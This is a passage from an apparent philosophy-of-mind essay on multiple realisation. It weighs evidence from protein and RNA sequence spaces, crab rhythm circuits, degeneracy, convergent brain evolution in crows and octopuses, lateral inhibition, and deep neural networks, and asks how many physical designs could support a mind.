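Most of these 10^93 proteins would be near-copies of others, so there would be fewer kinds of solution than proteins. The experiment gives a hint about the number of kinds, because each of the four finds belonged to a different family. If there were only four families, all equally common, four independent finds would all come from different families only about 9 per cent of the time. With ten equally common families, the chance would be about 50 per cent. There are probably more than four families, but four finds are too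 few to show how many more.

### Networks of working sequences

The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner has studied how working genetic sequences are related to one another. A genotype is a sequence of genetic material, and a phenotype is its observable result. *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks* describes a genotype network as a connected set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype, where two genotypes are linked if they differ by one small mutation. A population can move through the network one mutation at a time, keeping the same phenotype, and end up with genotypes very different from those it started with.

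Such networks are unsurprising in RNA because there are far more sequences than shapes. RNA has four kinds of building block, so there are 4^n sequences of length n, but they fold into only about 1.8^n shapes, according to *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*. At a length of 100, about 10^60 sequences fold into about 3 × 10^25 shapes, an average of 5 × 10^34 sequences per shape.

*Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* notes that the sequences that fold into one shape include both very robust and very fragile ones. Evolution can therefore reach a robust version by small steps. Two molecules can have the same shape but differ greatly in how much change they tolerate, so fragility depends on the realiser and not only on its role. If the same is true of brains, the human brain might be a fragile realiser of a role that something sturdier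 could also play.

Nobody has mapped such a network for brains. Biologists have good evidence of genotype networks in RNA, proteins and the DNA sites where regulatory proteins bind. For circuits of genes that regulate one another, *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks* describes the existing evidence as mostly indirect, coming from theoretical models and from related species whose gene circuits had different wiring but sometimes the same pattern of gene activity. All the members of an RNA network are made of RNA, so the network contains a great variety of designs in a single material.

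### A rhythm circuit in the crab

Nerve circuits are closer to minds than single molecules are. The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls movements of a crab's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, known as PD, LP and PY, repeatedly fire bursts of signals in that order.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. They reduced it to three model cells and varied the strengths of the synapses, which connect the cells, and each cell's mix of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through its membrane. About 2 per cent of the versions, or more than 400,000, had a rhythm within the range recorded in real animals. Some of these had very little else in common, and a channel or synapse that was strong in one could be weak in another.

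The simulation covered the whole range of settings, not just those next to a working one, so the 98 per cent that failed don't measure fragility. The share that works also depends on which values the modellers try. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, used a similar method on the circuit that drives a leech's heartbeat. They tried every combination of a set of values for eight conductances, more than 10 million versions in all. In either study, a wider or narrower set would have changed the share that worked. The variety among the working versions of the crab circuit doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

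Recordings from real crabs agree with the simulations. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that the animals have the same rhythm although their circuits differ in structure. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes the same result in a simpler type of model. The cells fire in the same order and with similar timing in every circuit, but seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94 per cent of the range the modellers allowed. The sample was too small to show how the parameters depended on one another.

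The working settings could be scattered, like the codes that add up to a multiple of ten, or connected in a network like Wagner's. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* examines this question using a model of a crab circuit with 31 adjustable conductances. The modellers found a continuous path between two very different settings along which the rhythm persisted, but steps away from the path soon destroyed it. The circuit was therefore fragile to some changes and robust to others. Changing one conductance alone could ruin the rhythm even when changing several together, in the right proportions, preserved it.

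*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), a modelling study from Marder's group, shows another such difference. In the model, the crab circuit's rhythm withstands changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the conductances of the cells' own ion channels. A single figure for the circuit's fragility would hide this difference.

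Heat reveals differences between circuits that look alike in normal conditions. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues (2012) removed the ganglion from crabs and warmed it. Between 7 and 23 degrees Celsius, the neurons of different animals kept almost the same relative timing. At higher temperatures the timing varied more from animal to animal, and at extreme temperatures the circuits lost their rhythm, though they recovered on cooling. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, also from Marder's group, calls such hidden differences "cryptic". Injecting current into a circuit can also expose these differences, by shifting the timing of its cells in ways that depend on the strengths of their connections.

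These experiments support both sides to some extent. The circuits of different crabs fail in different ways, so they can't all be the same mechanism with irrelevant variations. But they are equivalent only within a certain range of conditions. Fewer circuits would work in an animal that needed its rhythm at 30 degrees, which is a small-scale example of the constraint argument.

### Degeneracy

Biologists call this kind of equivalence degeneracy, without implying decline. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) argued that it occurs throughout biology. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* quotes the usual definition, the "ability of structurally different elements of a system to perform the same function", and contrasts it with redundancy. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, whereas one with two identical engines has redundancy.

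A boat with two engines loses both if its fuel is contaminated, but a boat with sails and oars can still be rowed when there is no wind. Cells similarly have more than one way to make ATP, as *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* points out. Glycolysis breaks down sugar without using oxygen, while oxidative phosphorylation uses oxygen. The two differ in efficiency and by-products, so a cell that switches between them still gets ATP but changes in other ways.

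*Multistability and metastability* describes Edelman and Gally's examples as ranging from the genetic code to social communication, where people can convey one message in countless ways. Some of these examples are stronger than others. Several three-letter codes in DNA specify exactly the same amino acid, but two sentences with the same message may differ in tone and emphasis, and whether they do the same thing depends on how much of that difference counts as part of the message.

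Degeneracy weakens the inference from fragility because it provides real cases of a function surviving a considerable change in structure. But the term covers everything from two settings of one circuit to two quite different chemical pathways, so finding degeneracy in the brain is not enough to show that there are two realisers in the sense philosophers dispute. A degenerate system also has a limited number of alternatives, and it may lose the function if they all fail.

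### How brains fail and how they cope

Whole brains are extremely sensitive to some disturbances. In 1943 Ralph Rossen, Herman Kabat and John Anderson reported experiments in which they stopped the blood flow to volunteers' brains with an inflatable cuff round the neck. The volunteers lost consciousness within about five to ten seconds and regained it after the blood returned. If the flow stops for several minutes, neurons start to die and the damage can be permanent. Even a small injury can put a person in a coma if it is in the upper brainstem.

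Other losses have surprisingly little effect. By most estimates, people with Parkinson's disease have lost perhaps half or more of the dopamine-producing cells in one region of the midbrain before they notice any difficulty moving. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy in children sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of the brain. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, though they usually have a weak hand and lose half their field of vision. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had this operation in childhood. They found the usual large-scale networks in the remaining hemisphere, with stronger connections between networks than in people with two hemispheres.

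Calling the brain fragile is therefore misleading without saying what it is fragile to. Stopping the blood supply disables the whole brain at once because nearly every cell depends on it. Cutting the power to a computer does much the same, and nobody concludes from this that few machines could run its software. Conversely, the children's recovery shows that human abilities can survive a very large loss of tissue, particularly when it happens early, but not that they could survive a change of material, since the remaining hemisphere is still made of neurons and grew under the control of the same genes.

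### Robust yet fragile

In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle propose a framework, highly optimised tolerance, to explain why complex systems tend to be both very resilient and very sensitive. In their view, systems that evolution or engineers have tuned for high performance become robust to the disturbances they usually meet and fragile to others, and this pattern is not an accident of evolution.

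*Complexity and robustness*, Carlson's description of her research for the James S. McDonnell Foundation, illustrates the idea with a toy model of a forest. A forester plants trees on a chessboard of squares, leaving some squares empty as firebreaks. Now and then a spark lands, and if it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive, but has to plant fewer trees to make room for the firebreaks that protect the others.

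If a forester fills a board of nine squares by nine with trees, a single spark burns all 81. If the forester instead clears the middle row and the middle column, 64 trees remain in four blocks of 16, and a spark that hits one block leaves 48 trees standing. But if one seedling then grows in the gap between two blocks, it joins them into a cluster of 33 trees, and a spark there burns all 33. Changing one square out of 81 has roughly doubled the damage. In a forest with trees scattered at random, one more seedling would make little difference, but ordinary sparks would do more damage.

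Carlson gives other examples of protection that backfires. Airbags save adults in high-speed collisions but can injure a small child in the front seat, even at low speed. The immune system protects the body from infection but sometimes attacks the body's own cells. Engineers may respond to such a weakness by adding another protection, such as sensors that estimate a passenger's size, which introduces new weaknesses.

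On this account, we should expect a highly tuned brain to be fragile in some respects whether or not there are other ways to build a mind. For instance, we can learn something about how airbags work from the danger they pose to children, but not how many other devices could protect a driver. The pattern is not limited to living things. Csete and Doyle argue in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* that biology and advanced technology differ greatly in their physical parts but are much more alike in organisation than most people realise. A silicon mind of similar complexity might well be just as fragile, though probably to different disturbances.

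The theory also gives some support to the view that there are few alternatives. Carlson and Doyle describe highly tuned systems as structured and "nongeneric", meaning that a random arrangement of the same parts would almost never resemble them. Carlson adds that anyone who takes such a system apart has very little latitude in putting it back together. If a human-like mind needs performance close to the best that is physically possible, its realisers may be confined to a small range of designs. But evolution only requires a brain that does well enough against its competitors, and hardly anyone would deny that a person who thinks a little more slowly than average has a human-like mind. This argument from optimisation can exclude fewer designs if a mind only has to meet a lower standard.

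### Variants or realisers?

The evidence from proteins and crabs shows that more than one arrangement can perform the same function. A critic of multiple realisation can accept this and reply that the arrangements are only variants of each other. One crab has more of a certain ion channel than another, just as one corkscrew has a slightly longer handle than another. In Polger and Shapiro's terms, this is ordinary variation within a kind, so it isn't a second way of realising the rhythm.

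The heating experiments weaken the comparison with handles, because the amounts of the different channels help produce the rhythm and also affect how it breaks down. But the critic can use the same experiments to argue that circuits which fail differently never had quite the same function, just as two watches that keep time equally well at room temperature differ in function if the job is to keep time in high heat and only one can do it.

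The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa rejects the idea that only variants are involved. He argues from compensatory differences, in which a change in one underlying property offsets a change in another and leaves the overall result exactly the same. For example, the electrical resistance of a wire is R = ρL/A, where L is its length, A its cross-sectional area and ρ the resistivity of the metal. Doubling both the length and the area leaves the resistance unchanged. An aluminium wire can match a copper wire of the same length if its area is about 1.6 times as large, because aluminium has about 1.6 times the resistivity.

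Similar laws apply to nerve fibres. The speed of a signal along a fibre depends on the fibre's diameter, the resistance of the fluid inside it, and the resistance and capacitance (ability to store charge) of its membrane. Different combinations of these quantities can give the same speed. If some mental abilities depend on such speeds, those abilities could have different realisers at the level of cells and molecules.

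Some critics suspect that multiple realisation only seems to occur because we describe minds coarsely and brains finely. They expect any real difference between two brains to show up as a difference between the two minds once the minds are described in enough detail. Compensation is a counterexample to this general argument. The two wires have the same resistance however precisely one measures it, so a difference in the parts doesn't have to produce a difference in the whole.

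One objection is that resistance is a quantity, while believing something or recognising a face doesn't seem to be. Aizawa answers that psychology does include quantities, such as how fine a detail someone can see, how far their eyes have adapted to the dark and how quickly they process information. He also suggests cases that involve no obvious quantity. Most people can name a celebrity in a photograph after a brief look. Someone whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated may need extra eye and head movements to give both hemispheres enough information before naming the same celebrity. A critic could still doubt that these two people exercise exactly the same ability, and Aizawa acknowledges that this doubt is reasonable while there are no established theories of how the brain produces such abilities.

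Aizawa's main biological case is human colour vision, which he discusses again in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022). The eye's light-detecting pigments vary in chemistry from person to person, and two chemically different pigments can absorb light of the same wavelengths. Whether this is one realisation or two depends on the standard for counting. In *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization* (2022), Aizawa argues that Polger and Shapiro's conception of realisation faces serious objections, so he sees no reason to count by their standard.

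Aizawa's examples show that the laws of nature allow one result to have different underlying causes, but not that this is common in the brain, a question he leaves open. They also wouldn't satisfy a critic who requires different mechanisms, since both wires conduct electricity in the same way.

For artificial minds, the number of realisers may matter less than whether one property can compensate for another. If it can, a substitute part doesn't have to match the original in every respect, as the aluminium wire shows. But compensation has limits. A glass rod a metre long would need a cross-section of millions of square kilometres to conduct as well as a thin copper wire of the same length, because glass has such a high resistivity. Whether silicon can replace neurons as aluminium can replace copper, or is as impractical as glass, depends on which properties of a neuron can offset each other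 and how far.

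## Similar abilities in separately evolved brains and in artificial networks

Evolution has produced complex brains more than once. Octopuses, crows and people can all learn, remember and solve problems, although their last common ancestor had no brain. Engineers have also trained artificial networks to do some of the same things. Nobody can build many kinds of mind to see which ones work, but researchers can compare the mechanisms behind an ability that has arisen separately several times, as Shapiro did in his argument from convergence.

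Two relevantly different mechanisms for the same ability prove that it has at least two realisers, whereas any number of matching cases only makes it more likely that it has few. Suppose ten mechanisms could support an ability and evolution was equally likely to produce any of them. Three independent lineages would all evolve the same one only once in a hundred times, so a three-way match would be strong evidence against there being ten. But evolution might produce one mechanism nine times out of ten because it is easy to reach from the body plan the lineages started with. All three would then have it about 73 per cent of the time, however many other mechanisms would work. Matches are therefore informative only to the extent that the lineages had different starting points.

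### What a crow sees

Most of the mammalian cortex is a sheet with six thin layers of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and their pallium (the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals) consists largely of clusters and thick bands of neurons. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021) reports that the two arrangements look so different that neurobiologists needed more than a century to identify the comparable regions. The main area for high-level cognition is at the front in mammals (the prefrontal cortex) and at the back in birds (the nidopallium caudolaterale).

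The bird's visual system nevertheless works in stages that resemble a mammal's. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* describes one region of the pallium that handles colour, orientation and brightness and passes signals to a second region, which recognises objects and learns complex categories.

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, looked for signs of conscious vision in the nidopallium caudolaterale. They trained two carrion crows to indicate whether they had seen a grey shape on a black screen. The shape appeared for 0.3 seconds in half of the trials and not at all in the others. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a red or blue square appeared. Red meant that the crow had to move its head if it had seen the shape and keep still if it hadn't. Blue meant the reverse. The crow could not predict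 the colour, so it could not prepare a particular movement during the delay.

The researchers made some of the shapes so faint that the crows reported seeing them only about half the time. When a crow answers "yes" to a faint shape in one trial and "no" to the same shape in another, the difference has to come from the crow. The team recorded the activity of 480 neurons across 40,995 trials.

In *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, a later analysis of the same data, Wagener and Nieder found 165 neurons whose activity during the delay distinguished clearly visible shapes from an empty screen. Of these, 47 also distinguished the faint shapes that the crow reported seeing from those it missed. Nineteen of the 47 fired more before a "yes" answer, and 28 fired more before a "no". Given one trial with a faint shape the crow reported and one with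 a faint shape it missed, the firing rate of an average neuron in this group would show which was which about 65 per cent of the time, almost as often as for a clear shape and an empty screen (67 or 68 per cent).

In a University of Tübingen press release, Nieder said that crows and primates may share this ability because their last common ancestor, 320 million years ago, already had conscious perception, or because the two lineages developed it separately. He held that in either case conscious experience can occur in differently structured brains and without a cerebral cortex. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, likewise concluded that birds can carry out the computations for consciousness in much the same way as primates.

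*Neuroscience of animal consciousness* accepts that the neurons predict the crows' answers but denies that the answers are reports of experience. The crows decide whether there is a shape on the screen, and neuroscientists have long used similar tasks to study such decisions without assuming that the animal is conscious. An electronic light sensor with a noisy signal would also "detect" a faint light sometimes and miss it at other times, and its internal signal would predict which. Few people would call the sensor conscious. The crows do far more than the sensor, since they remember the result and apply a changing rule to it, but these are also things they do, and the dispute is over whether experience accompanies them.

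The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brain without a layered cortex can detect a faint stimulus and keep the result available for later use. It is evidence about consciousness only if we accept a theory that connects consciousness with such abilities or with the circuits behind them. *Conscious birds* discusses one such theory, recurrent processing theory, which holds that perception becomes conscious when signals travel both up and down the sensory pathways. As *Conscious birds* describes it, the theory's anatomical requirement is connections in both directions, which a brain could have with or without layers.

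### Two origins for one circuit

Polger and Shapiro don't accept that birds and mammals realise the same abilities in different ways. They rely on the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten, who argued that both have the same basic circuit of three types of neuron. One type receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and passes them to a second type, which combines them. A third type sends the result out of the pallium. On this view, the layers of the mammalian cortex are just one way to arrange the circuit.

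Mallatt and Feinberg reply that a chain of three neurons is too simple to explain reasoning or memory. The lamprey, a jawless fish with a tiny brain, has the same circuit but none of the higher abilities of birds and mammals. They also point out that the wiring differs in detail. In birds, the neurons that combine signals send more extensive feedback to the others, and some input neurons connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in choosing movements. Such differences plausibly affect how a bird thinks, though Mallatt and Feinberg concede that nobody knows the circuits well enough to be sure.

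Both sides of this exchange assumed that birds and mammals inherited the three-neuron circuit from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested this assumption in chicks, mice and geckos. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should also develop the same way. To find out when each neuron forms, they injected chick embryos at different ages with a substance that marks newly made DNA and later looked for the marked cells.

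In the dorsal ventricular ridge, one of the two candidate regions of the chick's pallium, the neurons that receive sensory input form first, whereas in the mouse other cortical neurons form before them. The ridge also grows from a different part of the embryo's forebrain than the mammalian cortex does. Neurons in the second candidate region form on a schedule that matches neither the ridge nor the mouse cortex. In geckos, one circuit forms in the mammalian order and another in the order of the chick's ridge. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately and became alike in function.

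Only some parts of the circuits are new, however. The same team found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, are very similar in chicks and mice, while most excitatory neurons have diverged. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, which compares cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles, similarly found that the bird pallium shares most of its inhibitory types with the other animals. Among excitatory neurons, only those in regions related to the hippocampus have changed little. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that biologists still debate which regions of the pallium correspond in different animals.

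In a Stockholm University news item, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor that couldn't fly. These limbs evolved into wings separately, with a surface of feathers in birds and stretched skin in bats.

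Features that evolved separately can still work by the same mechanism. If two inventors who had never met both came up with the waiter's corkscrew, their corkscrews would work in the same way. Mallatt and Feinberg overlook this at one point. They list three further features that birds and mammals share: sensory inputs arranged as a map of the body, columns of fibres, and long fibres linking distant areas. They discount these because the two lineages evolved them separately. But a feature that evolved twice is better evidence for Shapiro's mental constraint thesis than one that both lineages inherited from a common ancestor.

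The 2025 findings therefore help both sides. They make birds and mammals a better test, because the circuits evolved more independently than Polger and Shapiro supposed. Similarities between the circuits favour the view that there are few workable designs. Mathematical modelling by a scientist at the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics (BCAM) indicates that similar functional constraints shaped both. Multiple realisation is favoured to the extent that the circuits differ in ways that affect what they do.

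### Octopuses and the origins of consciousness

The octopus is a more distant relation. Its brain forms a ring around its gullet, and about two-thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. A severed arm can still pull away from something harmful. Octopuses also learn by a partly different chemistry. In mammals, the best-known way of strengthening a connection between neurons depends on a protein, the NMDA receptor. Binyamin Hochner and colleagues (2003) found a similar lasting increase in connection strength in the octopus's main memory area, but it did not depend on that receptor.

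Mallatt and Feinberg used such comparisons to test whether consciousness, in the most basic sense of having any experience at all, is multiply realised. They counted an animal as conscious if its nervous system builds detailed maps of the world from several senses and it can learn complex new behaviour from rewards and punishments. Vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) met both criteria. Because the common ancestor of these groups had no brain, Mallatt and Feinberg concluded that consciousness had evolved three times.

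*Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (Feinberg and Mallatt, 2020) lists many features that the three groups share, including elaborate sense organs, many types of neuron, specialised but interconnected processing centres, sensory maps, memory, and mechanisms for attention. Putnam had already noted how alike the eyes of octopuses and mammals are, and both correct the blur that a simple spherical lens produces. Insects have compound eyes, whose many small lenses give a wider view and detect movement well but produce a less sharp image. Mallatt and Feinberg took the three separate origins as support for the mental constraint thesis, and call their position constrained multiple realisability.

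Part of this result follows from the way they chose the animals. If having sensory maps is a criterion for being conscious, then every animal counted as conscious will have them, and any animal that is conscious without them will be left out. The other similarities are more informative, though one would expect most of them in any animal that uses detailed senses to guide its movement. The evidence for one similarity is also incomplete, since researchers have found neurons that code for good and bad in vertebrates and arthropods but haven't looked for them in cephalopods.

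Three is the number of times that animals on one planet evolved a brain that met the two criteria, so we can't infer from it how many ways there are to be conscious, either.

Mallatt and Feinberg have a clearer case of different mechanisms in the nerve fibres that squid and fish use to escape from danger. The squid gets fast signals from thickness, with giant fibres 1 to 1.5 millimetres across, and the fish gets them from myelin, with fibres only 0.04 to 0.09 millimetres across. This is an instance of Aizawa's compensatory differences, and it answers Polger and Shapiro's objection that the wires in Aizawa's example all resist current in the same way. The fish's fibre has a structure that the squid's lacks, so the two differ in more than their measurements. But fast conduction is a property of a fibre, not a mental state, so the case shows only that a part of a nervous system can have more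 than one realiser.

### Sharpening edges in crabs, mammals and chips

In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Daniel Weiskopf argues for multiple realisation from lateral inhibition, a process much closer to perception. Each active cell in the eye dampens the signals of its neighbours, which makes edges stand out. Suppose a row of six cells receives light of strength 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each cell's output is its own input minus a fifth of the combined input of its two neighbours. If the light continues unchanged beyond both ends of the row, the outputs are 6, 6, 4, 14, 12 and 12. The dark and bright sides differ by 6 away from the edge but by 10 at the edge, because the last dark cell's output falls to 4 and the first bright cell's rises to 14.

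Horseshoe crabs and mammals both use lateral inhibition in their eyes, but with different parts. The crab's compound eye has about a thousand units, connected by a seemingly random tangle of fibres that release histamine to inhibit their neighbours. The mammalian retina has neat layers and many more types of cell. Its inhibition seems to begin in horizontal cells, which have precise connections, use the transmitter GABA, and are joined electrically so they can act as a single sheet. Nobody could expect the crab's mechanism to work in a mammal's eye. Weiskopf adds that human touch also uses lateral inhibition, with neurons unlike those in the retina, so one species can have several realisers of the same process.

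Shapiro used lateral inhibition as evidence for his thesis because unrelated animals keep evolving it. Weiskopf accepts that there are constraints but considers them "mainly functional". They require active cells to suppress their neighbours, but the types of cell and chemical involved can vary. He points to silicon retinas, electronic circuits that engineers have been building since the 1980s. These respond to light much as biological retinas do, although they contain no cells or transmitters.

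A critic can apply Polger and Shapiro's conditions and say that histamine and GABA are like the red and black handles of two corkscrews. If all that matters is that each unit suppresses its neighbours, crabs, mammals and chips do the same thing in the same way. Weiskopf replies that this classes mechanisms as physically alike merely because they perform the same function, which assumes what the critic has to prove. Neurobiologists, who have their own reasons for classifying cells, would put the two retinas in different categories. He also argues that the differences have effects beyond lateral inhibition. For example, a drug that blocks transmitter release would disable a biological retina but would not affect a chip.

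Whichever way one counts, a silicon device can perform this step of vision, but the step is simple. Weiskopf connects it to experience through Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes that people see where a gradual change in brightness begins and ends. The standard explanation is that lateral inhibition produces them, though he acknowledges that this may be wrong. Nobody has suggested that a silicon retina sees the stripes.

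### Shared neurons and shared ancestry

All the animals in these comparisons think with neurons. These cells signal by letting charged atoms through a membrane, and they communicate using many of the same transmitters, including glutamate, GABA and dopamine. The animals inherited these components from ancestors that had nerve cells but no brain. Even the separately evolved eyes of octopuses and vertebrates develop with the help of versions of the same gene, Pax6. A critic of multiple realisation can therefore argue that brains have repeatedly evolved from the same components, and that this is no evidence of what could be built from different ones.

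The reply counts against treating crows or octopuses as evidence for silicon minds. It counts less against the claim that different wiring can support the same ability, since the same components can be wired in different ways. The shared components also weaken the case for constraint. If bird and mammal circuits are alike partly because both inherited the same ancient inhibitory neurons, that part of the resemblance isn't due to a shortage of alternatives.

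The best natural test would be a brain that evolved from different cells. Comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals, may have evolved nerve cells independently. Mallatt and Feinberg cite the animals' unusual set of transmitters as evidence, although other biologists dispute the idea. But comb jellies have only a net of nerves and no brain. Plants also have electrical signals, carried by calcium where animals mostly use sodium, but Feinberg and Mallatt point out that rigid cell walls prevent plant cells from branching and connecting as neurons do. Every known animal with a complex mind therefore uses neurons, which could be because only neurons can support such a mind or because no alternative has had the opportunity to evolve. Distinguishing these explanations requires systems that don't descend from animals.

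### Deep networks as realisers

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) consider artificial neural networks the most plausible examples so far of human mental abilities in another kind of system. Deep learning trains a network with many layers by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of its connections until it performs well on a task. These networks recognise speech and objects, play strategic games and produce fluent text. Polger and Shapiro's complaint about hypothetical androids, that stories are not data, does not apply to these networks because they exist.

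Two systems that do the same task may not share an ability, because they might do it by different means. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies differently from a person working on paper. McGrath and Russin therefore cite evidence from inside the networks. Linguists describe a sentence with a parse tree, a diagram that shows which words belong together, such as "the old dog" in "the old dog barked". Researchers have reconstructed such trees from the internal states of language models, and the trees seem to play a causal part in the models' grammatical behaviour. If so, language models rely on some of the structure that linguists use to explain human speech.

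William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that apparent cases of multiple realisation disappear once one describes brain states as neuroscientists do. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function, and recognise the same area in different species despite physical differences. McGrath and Russin answer that this argument can't be extended to machines. An artificial network has no anatomy in common with a brain, so one could say it has a prefrontal cortex only if "prefrontal cortex" meant anything that does a certain job. Mental states would then be identical to "brain states" that silicon can also have, as Putnam and Fodor already believed.

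They also reject the idea that psychologists can ignore the brain if the mind is multiply realisable, an idea they find in both Fodor and his opponents. Chess can be played with many kinds of pieces, even coconuts on a beach. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about chess from the shape of the pieces, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching would get a useful clue from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. Similarly, engineers can learn from brains how to build a network that recognises objects, and the network can still be a different realiser of that ability.

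McGrath and Russin say it is only plausible that present networks or their successors will qualify as other realisations of human abilities. They say that showing this for a particular network and a particular ability would take more detailed technical work.

### Do separately trained networks become alike?

If hard tasks have few solutions, as the contravariance principle holds, networks that start from different random settings should end up with similar internal workings. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening on a large scale. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and some items have more similar lists than others. If the same items have similar lists in two networks, the networks' representations are alike in that respect, even if the individual numbers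 are completely different.

Huh and his colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike in which images they represented as similar. They then used pictures and their captions to compare vision models with language models. A vision model trained without text and a language model trained without pictures still matched to some extent in which items they represented as similar, and better language models matched more closely. The researchers hypothesise that all the models are approaching the same representation of the world, because the pictures and captions have the same causes.

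The agreement between vision and language models was far from complete, with a highest score of about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If each model lists an item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand others, an average of between one and two of the ten appear on both lists, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and his colleagues left open whether such a score indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

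Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić tested the hypothesis more critically in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated, so part of the apparent trend comes from size. They shuffled the items to estimate the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. Most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

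Even genuine agreement between networks doesn't show that they independently found the only solution. Many have a similar architecture, learn by the same method and train on overlapping collections of pictures and text from the internet, much as related species share ancestry. People also chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so vision and language models learn from material that human minds have already organised.

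Comparisons with brains have followed a similar course. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of macaque monkeys, although it hadn't been trained to predict them. McGrath and Russin cite comparable findings for hearing and language. But Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that as networks reached or exceeded human accuracy, their resemblance to primate vision levelled off and by some measures declined. The newer networks may be using visual strategies that primates don't use.

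Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) had already found a difference of this kind. They generated artificial images and sounds that had almost the same effect on a late stage of a network as a natural image or sound, so the network classified them the same way. People often could not recognise them as anything, and other networks usually couldn't either, which suggests that each network had learned to ignore some differences that other networks do not. A network can thus predict brain responses to ordinary pictures well and still treat some pictures as identical when they look completely different to a person.

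Some of the reported resemblance between language models and brains may also be due to how researchers measured it. Brain activity in a scanner changes slowly, so two scans taken a moment apart look alike. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined three widely used sets of recordings. When the test scans were chosen at random from the same recordings as the training scans, a trivial model that used only the time between scans did better than the language models.

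Overall, the evidence suggests partial convergence. For tasks such as object recognition, most good solutions seem to share some features but differ in many others. Accuracy can keep improving while resemblance to the brain declines, which counts against a strong form of the constraint argument, on which the best solution to a hard visual problem must be the brain's.

### Common organisation in different materials

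Where convergence occurs, the same organisation recurs, and it can do so in different materials, as a lens does in the living cells of an eye and the plastic of a phone camera. Convergence therefore supports Shapiro against Fodor less than it may seem to.

The brains of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods are all divided into modules, with many connections within each module and few between them. Mallatt and Feinberg describe computer simulations in which networks do best with this arrangement when connections are penalised. The simulated networks contain no living tissue, so the advantage of modules can't depend on any special property of neurons.

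Convergence among animals alone is not enough to tell whether a task requires a particular organisation or a particular material, because animal brains are all made of much the same material. When a machine made of different material arrives at the same organisation, that is evidence that the task requires the organisation. Stronger convergence between brains and machines strengthens this argument for artificial minds, even though it makes Fodor's picture of endlessly varied realisers less likely. Weak convergence also leaves room for artificial minds, provided the machine really has the ability, because then there is more than one way to achieve it.

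This reasoning applies only to abilities that machines have. It can't show that the material is irrelevant to another property, such as having experiences, if nobody can tell whether the machine has that property. The networks also match the brain only in abstract patterns of activity. To compare them, researchers usually fit a formula that converts the network's numbers into predicted brain responses, and a good fit doesn't mean the physical processes in the chip resemble those in the tissue.

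### From single abilities to a whole mind

By 2024, according to McGrath and Russin, the best artificial systems equalled or surpassed people on many tasks in language, vision and strategic games, and such systems have improved considerably since. This is strong evidence that performing those tasks well doesn't require living tissue. A chess program that can beat any human being does find good moves, even if it lacks other things people have, so some critics' objection that these systems merely mimic human abilities is hard to sustain for every case.

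The systems still differ from people in how they acquire their abilities and in how those abilities fit together. A ten-year-old has probably heard fewer than a hundred million words, whereas the largest language models train on trillions. A model's connection strengths usually stay fixed after training, so it can use notes about a conversation but does not change with experience as a person does. A child's language also develops along with walking, hunger, friendships and fear, and each of these affects the others. Language models have learned mainly from what people wrote, without going through most of what the writing describes.

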